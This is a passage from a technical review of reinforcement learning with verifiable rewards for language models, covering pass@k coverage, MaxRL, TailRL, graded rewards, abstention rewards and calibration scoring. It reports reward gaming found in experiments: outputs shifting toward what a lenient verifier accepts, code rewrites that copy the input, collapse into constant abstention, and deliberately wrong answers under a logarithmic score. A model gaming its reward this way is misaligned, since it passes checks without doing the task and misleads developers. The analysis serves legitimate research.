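| Trained model | Both models solve | Gained by training | Lost by training | Neither solves |
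|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but training still made the models far more reliable on the questions they could still answer. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored higher, at 40% compared with 30%.

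The counts make the imbalance look larger than it is. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 3.6 questions for each one it gained, but its starting model solved 2,563 questions and failed 841, so it had about three times as many to lose as to gain. After training, it no longer solved 6.8% of the questions the starting model had solved, and it solved 5.7% of those the starting model had failed. Chance also produces some gains and losses, even between two runs of the same model, because a question that a model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 37% chance of going unsolved in a run of 1,000. Chance could easily produce the 23 losses and 16 gains of Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B, but not the 175 losses and 48 gains of ProRL-1.5B-v2.

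Two further results suggest that the losses are real. Wu and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by other models. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token, so a higher value means the text is less likely under that model. On AIME 2024 questions that only the starting model solved, the perplexity of solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 1.70 to 2.12 after training. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by reinforcement learning with DAPO and by supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning kept or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO narrowed it on four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts it scored 55.2%, compared with 66.9%. This is perhaps because supervised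 fine-tuning can copy methods from outside the model, while reinforcement learning has to sample them first.

Wu and colleagues also found that some trained models became more uncertain about individual tokens while their final answers became less varied. Token entropy, which Zhu and colleagues tracked, is therefore an unreliable guide to how many different answers a model will produce.

### The case that training improves the reasoning behind the answers

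Wen and colleagues reply that pass@k counts correct answers even when the model reached them by bad reasoning. This objection is strong on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would solve 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts, and nearly all of them with 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that the starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 at 8,192 attempts and the trained model 83.3%. Language models do not guess uniformly, but with that many attempts the comparison is weak evidence about reasoning. Random guessing is a much smaller problem on programming tasks, where a response has to pass tests.

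The reply has a theoretical part and an experimental one. The theory concerns the *chain of thought*, the working a model writes before its answer. Let $p_c$ be the chance that a response's working is correct, meaning both accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct working ends in a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed working does. Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha > \beta$, which they call logical coherence. They also assume that groups are large enough for stable estimates and contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO's average advantages are then

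$$
\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct working}, \qquad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed working},
$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, although the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose a fifth of responses have correct working, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed working does so 30% of the time. The average advantage is +0.97 for correct working and −0.24 for flawed working.

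These are averages over all flawed responses. A flawed response that reaches the right answer gets an advantage of +1.18 in this example, the same as a sound one. The last step of Wen and colleagues' argument, that $p_c$ increases monotonically during training, does not follow. Moya and colleagues' experiment with misleading hints, described in the previous section, is a counterexample. Before reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted every correct response and about 56% of incorrect ones, so $\alpha$ was 1, $\beta$ was about 0.56 and logical coherence held. GRPO still made correct responses almost disappear. It shifted the incorrect responses towards the kind that the verifier accepts, which raised $\beta$ almost to 1, whereas Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall as training proceeds. They accept that logical coherence may fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning,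 but in this experiment training reduced correct responses even though logical coherence held.

The theorem is still useful for showing that, in one update, a reward for answers on average favors sound working whenever sound working succeeds more often. Whether this preference lasts depends on how easily the model can find flawed methods that reliably pass. On hard mathematics problems with numerical answers, such methods may be rare.

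Wen and colleagues defined *CoT-pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses has both a correct answer and correct working. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which DAPO's developers trained from it. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each chain of thought several times. They reported results under three rules, which counted the working as correct if at least one, a majority, or all of the judgements were favourable.

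On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as $k$ grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model cannot have memorised the answers. On MATH-500 and AMC23 the models differed little, because the base model already solved most problems within a few attempts. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers, unlike DAPO's training problems, which have integer answers.

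They also repeated the DAPO training run and judged the model's working at intervals. The share of correct answers with correct working rose from the first steps, and CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed working. An answer-only reward provides no further signal at that point.

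These results depend on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems, but an 8-billion-parameter model will make mistakes over so many responses. If it approves some flawed chains, repeated sampling helps the base model, which produces more of them, and the true gap is wider than measured. Rejecting sound chains seems more worrying. The judge has to mark incomplete working as incorrect, and it comes from a family of reasoning models that write everything out, so it could reject a base model's legitimate solutions because they skip steps.

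The ICLR 2026 version of the paper claims that RLVR can extend the reasoning boundary in both mathematics and coding. The 2025 version covered only mathematics and named this as a limitation. Code would be an important addition because passing a test suite by luck is much harder than guessing a three-digit number.

Yue and colleagues' strongest claim, that the base model already contains every correct line of reasoning, looks overstated. Wu and colleagues themselves found questions that only the trained models solved, and on three puzzle tasks ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of samples tested. But Wu and colleagues also found losses on tasks outside mathematics, and the objection about lucky numerical answers only partly explains them. A model can reason better on most problems and still lose the ability to find some solutions.

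### Giving more weight to rare successes

All of these comparisons used some version of ordinary RLVR, so the loss of coverage may come partly from its objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests this with MaxRL, which maximizes an approximation of the logarithm of the success probability instead of the probability itself.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 responses per prompt, and tested both models on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on each benchmark, and its pass@k at large $k$ was higher than the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO showed the usual decline in pass@k at large $k$. With a perfect verifier to select correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage. This reduction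 requires such a verifier at the time of use, which may be available for programs or formal proofs.

Smaller experiments show more clearly when the change of objective helps. In one, a network with about 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes from a supply of a million, enough that none had to be repeated. The experiment compared RLOO, GRPO and MaxRL, using between 4 and 128 responses per maze. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation, did worse with 128 responses than MaxRL with 4. GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. Under RLOO and GRPO, the two older methods, pass@k fell almost to pass@1, which means that if the model failed a maze once, it would nearly always fail it again.

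In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Two older methods, GRPO and RLOO, reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly, so a developer with time for only 10 passes would have done better with GRPO or RLOO. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and ended with a higher pass@1, and its pass@k fell much less.

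The weight each prompt gets explains the apparent conflict between MaxRL's results and those of Zhu and colleagues, which arises because the basic form of MaxRL averages over successes alone. The table shows the advantages for a correct and an incorrect response in a group of eight, for the version of MaxRL that subtracts a baseline.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Positive-only | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
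| 1 | +1 and 0 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +7 and −1 |
| 4 | +1 and 0 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| 7 | +1 and 0 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.14 and −1 |
| 8 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Positive-only training gives a prompt with seven successes seven times as much total positive weight as a prompt with one. MaxRL instead reinforces successes strongly on prompts where they are rare and hardly at all where they are common, so it puts little pressure on the model to settle on one solution to a problem it can already solve. This fits the finding that, throughout training, MaxRL produced at least one correct response on a larger share of prompts than GRPO did.

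The comparison is limited because the researchers who invented MaxRL ran these experiments, the larger models again came from the Qwen family, and all training used fresh samples. The researchers leave training on older samples to future work.

### What a threshold discards

All the rewards so far have had two values. In many tasks, answers can also be scored between wrong and right, and a developer can either use that score as the reward or set a pass mark. TailRL, the tail-likelihood method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, extends MaxRL to such graded scores. One of the test tasks is drawing a box around an object in a photograph. The reward is the area that the proposed box shares with the true one, divided by the total area the two cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

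A binary version of the reward might accept any box with an overlap above 0.5. In a group of four boxes with overlaps of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, it would accept the last two and reject the first two. Ramasubramanian and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way has no reason to improve a box once it passes, and can end up good at the chosen threshold but poor at stricter ones. The policy also doesn't learn that a near miss is better than a box in the wrong corner.

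| Method | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 0.5, GRPO | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Overlap minus group mean | −0.33 | −0.13 | +0.08 | +0.38 |
| TailRL | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.29 |

The pass mark reinforces a mediocre box and an excellent one equally. The plain graded reward favours the better box but still reinforces the mediocre one slightly. TailRL reinforces only the best box. It divides the credit for each level of overlap among the boxes that exceed it, so when only one box exceeds a level, that box gets all the credit for it.

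GRPO, RLOO and TailRL were all trained with the graded overlap as the reward. TailRL with 16 samples per image achieved a higher average overlap, and a larger share of boxes with overlap above 0.5, than GRPO or RLOO with 1,024. So a graded reward preserves information that a threshold discards, but how much of that information training uses depends on the algorithm.

In a harder test, Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect rewrite and the speedup for a correct one, so copying the input gave a reward of 1. At the start of training, 74.4% of responses were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs passed every test, and their average reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect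 programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. On new programs, the average speedup from the best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 for TailRL, 0.98 for GRPO, and 0.96 for RLOO.

GRPO and RLOO failed here even when judged by average reward. Training stalled at copying, a safe intermediate strategy, and didn't reach a much better one. A binary reward for passing the tests would have been worse, because copying would then have earned the full reward.

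### An argument for plain right and wrong

Yang (2026) makes the opposite recommendation in *Physics-R1*. Yang trains Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads images and text, on physics problems with diagrams, many of them from olympiads. The binary reward depends only on the final answer. It is 1 if the answer matches the reference as an option letter, a number within 1% or an equivalent formula, and 0 otherwise. The alternative reward is the sum of five terms, limited to between −1 and 1. The terms cover the answer, its format, the consistency of its physical units, the form of its symbols and respect for conservation laws.

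After the same number of training steps, the binary reward led to higher scores on three of four open-ended benchmarks, by up to 8.9 points, and equal scores on the fourth. The training recipe that used the binary reward raised the model's score on a new set of 500 olympiad problems by 18.3 points, averaged over three runs.

According to Yang, once an algorithm normalizes rewards within a group, partial credit matters mainly when it changes the ranking of responses, and it mostly changes the ranking of wrong answers. A wrong answer with tidy units then ranks above one without them, so the policy learns to write tidy units.

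Normalization can make this much worse. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, good format earns 0.1, and half of a group's responses are well formatted. If half the answers are also correct, independently of format, then after division by the standard deviation, good format raises a response's advantage by 0.2. If all the answers are wrong, only format varies, and it raises the advantage by 2. The same bonus therefore counts ten times as much on problems the model cannot solve, where a group of all wrong answers would have no effect under the binary reward.

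The two recommendations are compatible because the intermediate values measure different things. Overlap and program speed measure the goal itself, so an overlap of 0.9 is better than 0.6, and a program that runs three times faster is better than one that runs twice as fast. Consistent units, by contrast, may not bring a wrong physics answer any closer to the right one. The overlap reward also mostly separates good responses from better ones, while Yang's extra terms mostly separate wrong responses from each other.

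Yang's algorithm also differs from TailRL in dividing by the group's standard deviation, which inflates small differences. Yang tested only one design of graded reward, so the result is stronger evidence against that combination of terms than against partial credit in general. The scores also depend on a language model that judges open-ended answers. Replacing it with another judge changed absolute scores by as much as 37 points, although every improvement over the base model remained an improvement.

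### Adding several rewards together

Yang's five-part reward illustrates a general difficulty with adding together rewards for different qualities, which is that the policy is trained only on the total. With the equally weighted accuracy and format rewards of *DeepSeek-R1*, a right answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both get a reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. A larger accuracy reward gives the right answer a higher advantage, but it does not help in groups where every answer is wrong.

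Ramasubramanian and colleagues used a mixed reward of this kind to train Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to click on the right element of a user interface shown in a screenshot. The reward ranged from 0 to 2.5 and combined closeness to the target, a bonus for clicking inside it and a bonus for correct format. They changed only the formula for the advantage between runs.

RLOO and TailRL hit the target about equally often with one attempt. TailRL did better with repeated attempts, needing 8 with the smaller model and 4 with the larger one to match what RLOO achieved with 1,024. GRPO did much worse than either. At both model sizes, one attempt by the TailRL model succeeded more often than 1,024 attempts by the GRPO model.

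All three methods had the same mixture of rewards, so the mixture alone cannot explain GRPO's result. The likely cause is the division by the standard deviation, which is the main difference between GRPO and RLOO. If every click in a group misses by a similar distance, the division turns differences of a few pixels, or a missing bracket in the format, into updates as large as those for the difference between a hit and a miss. The experiment did not vary the reward's components one at a time, so it cannot confirm this explanation or show which component harmed training.

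## Experiments that reward abstaining or stating confidence

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the model's reward but never lower it. To change this, developers have either given abstaining its own reward or asked the model to state its confidence and scored that number against the verifier's verdict.

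### The abstention threshold

Suppose the policy's best answer to a question passes the verifier with probability $p$, and abstaining earns $r_a$. Answering earns $r_w + (r_c - r_w)\,p$ on average, so a policy that maximizes reward answers only if

$$
p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.
$$

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
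| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| +1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| +1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The threshold depends only on where the abstention reward falls between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, a threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors. A developer could therefore set a penalty of 9 for questions about drug doses and 1 for questions about films.

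In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued against grading an abstention as an error. They said this gives guessing a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so models learn to guess when they are unsure.

The rule assumes that the policy can identify which of its answers are more likely to be correct. A policy that cannot do this can compare only its average accuracy with the threshold, so it does best by answering every question or none.

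GRPO applies the same rule inside each group. An abstention gets a positive advantage exactly when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below the threshold. If the rewards are +1, 0 and −1, a group with four abstentions, one correct answer and three wrong ones has a mean reward of −0.25, so each abstention gets an advantage of +0.38. With three correct answers and one wrong one, each abstention gets −0.38. But the comparison uses the policy's current accuracy, which further training might have raised.

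### Two reward values against three

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version used a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other used a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives averages over the four sets, in percent.

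| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | none | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | ternary | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | none | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | ternary | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | none | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| | binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
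| | ternary | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | none | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | ternary | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Models trained with the binary reward gave the most correct answers in every setting and almost never abstained, as expected from a threshold of zero. Without documents, they also gave more wrong answers than the untrained models. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points and the error rate by 29 to 58 points.

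Most of the abstentions were sensible. The ternary Llama model abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, while the binary one gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. Training on factual questions also did not lead the model to abstain often on arithmetic. It abstained on 2.7% of GSM8K problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than it solved before training.

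Wei and colleagues rank methods by a truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average ternary reward, so the ternary version, unlike the binary one, was trained on the test's scoring rule. The ranking held under three different judge models, so the quirks of a single judge don't explain it, but the ternary version's training advantage still could. The binary version is still better for someone who loses nothing by a wrong answer.

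### Tuning the abstention reward

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, while keeping the reward at +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. These figures are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

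Under the threshold rule, raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should remove answers that are right between 50% and 75% of the time. The share of questions the model answered fell by 9.7 percentage points and the share it answered correctly fell by 6.1 points, so 63% of the removed answers were correct, which is within the predicted range. Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed answers that were right only 13% of the time, below the predicted 25% to 50%, though the comparison is between separately trained models.

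Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counts as half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the neutral model 49.2. The case against the negative reward is stronger, because even when each abstention subtracts half a point, the neutral model scores 25.2 and the model trained with the negative reward 23.1.

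Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a wider sweep in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two smaller models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Before training and without that option, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.5%.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: correct | wrong | abstained | Qwen: correct | wrong | abstained |
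|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

When abstaining earned −0.5, neither model abstained, since a blind guess among four options earns the same on average. Granite's behaviour then changed abruptly as the threshold passed its average accuracy of about 47%, as would be expected of a model that can barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen's behaviour changed gradually, perhaps because it is more accurate and better at recognising its errors.

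Jha and colleagues report that abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without severe losses of accuracy. This seems fair for Qwen, but Granite's abstention rate varies from 7% to 100% within that range. Each test used only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be chance, but Granite's rise to 100% abstention is far too large to be.

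On the open-ended problems of MATH, by contrast, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. Only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention, so GRPO had almost none to reinforce. With an abstention reward of −0.25, the trained model never abstained.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix this with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In the first version, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" on a random 30% of the training questions. With an abstention reward of −0.5, the resulting model answered 35% of MATH problems correctly and 26% wrongly, compared with 46% and 54% for the original model. In the second version, they used "I don't know" for every question the original model had got wrong. This did worse, with 21.3% correct and 33.7% wrong at the same reward. About 60% of the training examples in this version taught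 abstention, which Jha and colleagues suspect was too many for reinforcement learning to undo. At an abstention reward of 0, the second version abstained on 96% of problems, although the original model could solve nearly half.

### How a fixed reward can teach too much abstaining

A threshold of 50% cannot by itself explain why a model abstains on problems it would usually solve. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace this to the mixture of responses in each group early in training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell. In the worst run, with a batch size of 64, Llama soon abstained on every question, so all responses earned the same reward and learning stopped.

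Gao and colleagues examined the groups that mix abstentions with other responses, since only these can teach a policy anything about abstaining. Most of them contained only abstentions and wrong answers. Such a group has two reward values, so GRPO gives its abstentions the same positive advantage whether abstaining is rewarded with 0 or −0.9. Lowering the abstention reward therefore doesn't stop these groups from reinforcing abstention unless it falls to the reward for a wrong answer.

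Updates that make "I don't know" more likely on hard questions are reasonable for those questions, but they cause damage by affecting others. The response is the same text whatever the question, so these updates probably make it more likely on easy questions too, before the policy has learned to answer them reliably.

The remedy has two parts. The first is a reward that depends on the whole group of responses. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn +1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. Wei and colleagues had tried a similar idea with fixed labels. They marked a question as unknown if 256 samples from the original model contained no correct answer, but this did not improve on the plain ternary reward. Gao and colleagues' version updates its estimate of which questions are unknown as the policy learns.

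This reward also changes the threshold below which abstaining is the better choice. In a group of eight where the other seven responses all attempt the question, an abstention receives +1 with probability $(1-p)^7$ and an answer receives +1 with probability $p$. These probabilities are equal when $p$ is about 20%, so abstaining is better only below that level, compared with 50% under the ternary reward. The threshold is lower in larger groups. But if most of the other responses abstain, the group is less likely to contain a correct answer, so an abstention is more likely to receive +1.

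The second part of the remedy is a two-stage training schedule. In the first stage, half the data use a binary reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, so groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect on training. The other half use the group-dependent reward, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining. In the second stage, all the data use the group-dependent reward. The table gives results on Natural Questions in percent.

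| Training | Llama: correct | wrong | abstained | Qwen: correct | wrong | abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

The results depended on the reward schedule. Training Llama with the group-dependent reward alone from the start gave an accuracy of only 36.0%. When the first stage used the binary reward alone, Llama stopped abstaining completely, and the second stage could not restore abstention because there were no abstentions left to reinforce.

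Whether the fixed ternary reward made the models abstain too much depends partly on how bad errors are. Scored by that reward, correct answers minus wrong ones, the ternary Llama model gets 23.4 and the KARL model gets 26.0, so ternary training failed to find a better policy that existed. For Qwen, the ternary model scores 6.8 and the KARL model 2.1, so a developer who thinks an error is as bad as a correct answer is good should prefer the more cautious ternary model. The evidence for KARL is stronger on questions unlike the training data. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the ternary reward cut Llama's accuracy from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised it to 57.7% and still reduced errors from 43.9% to 9.5%.

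The two groups also got different results with the same reward. Wei and colleagues' Llama model, trained with the ternary reward on CRAG, abstained on about 25% of Natural Questions when it had no documents, while Gao and colleagues' version, trained on Natural Questions itself, abstained on 54%. The three reward values determine the ideal threshold for abstaining, but training data and settings seem to have a large effect on how closely a model follows it.

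### Abstaining for full reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary reward. The verifier, a 32-billion-parameter language model, compares the whole response with passages retrieved from the web. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

The threshold is then 100%. A policy that always abstains gets the maximum reward, while an answer that is 99% likely to be right gets slightly less on average. The reward never favors answering over abstaining, so only the KL penalty can keep the model answering. Chen and colleagues include that penalty to preserve the original model's correct answers.

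The filtered model from the discussion of equally rewarded responses shows how this could work. Under a weak penalty, the ideal policy removes the wrong answers and keeps the original ratio of correct answers to abstentions. Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 30% and abstains 10%. The filtered model then answers correctly 86% of the time and abstains 14%. If the original model's rates on a harder question are 5% correct, 85% wrong and 10% abstaining, the filtered model answers correctly 33% of the time and abstains 67%. Abstention rises with difficulty even though correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward.

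A real policy often can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and then the strength of the KL penalty matters. If the original model abstains 10% of the time, the penalty for always abstaining is $\beta \log 10$, or 0.0023 units of reward at the $\beta$ of 0.001 that Chen and colleagues used for their larger model. An error rate of 1% lowers the reward by 0.01, so at the optimum the KL penalty would do little to keep an uncertain model answering. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, and this limit may have done much to keep the model answering.

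In practice, the model did not start abstaining on every question. For Qwen3-8B, the average share of wrong answers on two sets of short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the prompt told the model to guess instead of abstaining, it was about as accurate as before, so it had learned to withhold doubtful answers without losing the knowledge it needed for correct ones. In long responses, the share of false claims fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

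Chen and colleagues compared this binary reward with a graded reward equal to the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports. The graded reward also reduced false claims, but it lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the binary reward. They attribute the difference to partial credit for changes of style. The binary verifier checks only for contradictions, so a false claim that the retrieved pages never mention still earns the full reward.

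### Scoring a stated confidence

An abstention reveals only that the model's confidence is below one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

$$
R = c - (q - c)^2,
$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

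If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$
p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .
$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the policy does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 if the stated confidence is 0.3, but −0.4 if it is 1.

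Abstaining is never worthwhile under this reward, because an honest answer earns at least 0 however doubtful it is. The user chooses the confidence threshold, and can ignore answers below 50% for one purpose and below 90% for another.

### Why the confidence score must be bounded

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that honest confidence gets the best expected score. The logarithmic score is proper too. It adds $\log q$ to the reward for a correct answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Honest confidence then earns

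$$
p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).
$$

| Chance of being right | Honest reward, Brier | Honest reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | +0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average. The policy earns more by giving the certainly wrong answer until its honest answer has about a 65% chance of being right.

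Damani and colleagues prove when this can happen. Let $S(q,1)$ be the penalty for stating confidence $q$ in a correct answer, $S(q,0)$ the penalty in a wrong answer, and $\lambda$ the reward for correctness. The honest reward rises with $p$ at the rate

$$
\lambda - \big[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\big].
$$

For the Brier score, the bracket is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which is never more than 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the bracket is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness is enough. A developer could restrict the stated confidence to between 0.01 and 0.99, but the reward for correctness would then have to be at least 4.6 to give the same guarantee.

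Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test whether a model would exploit this. The model receives up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. It can instead give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. A model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer nearly every time and was never right, while one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time.

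The game's prompt encouraged this behaviour by naming the invalid answer. The logarithmic score did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Accuracy there was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, did find the collapse on ordinary mathematics problems. When they included the logarithmic score in a single combined reward, training often ended with a model that refused to answer and stated very low confidence.

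They stop the confidence score from affecting the answer by computing two separate advantages. The tokens of the solution receive one based only on correctness, and the tokens of the confidence statement receive one based only on the confidence score. For the second advantage, they compare each response with others in the group that had the same verdict, so the model isn't penalized twice for a wrong solution. With this separation, the logarithmic score worked. Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.7% on MATH-500 after 1,024 steps, compared with 75.1% for the Brier score after 512. The guarantee therefore requires a bounded score when one reward trains the whole response, but not when each part has its own reward.

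### Calibration and accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of them to create uncertainty. They measured *calibration error* by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy in each band. The last two columns are averages over six sets of questions outside the training data, covering facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

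| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
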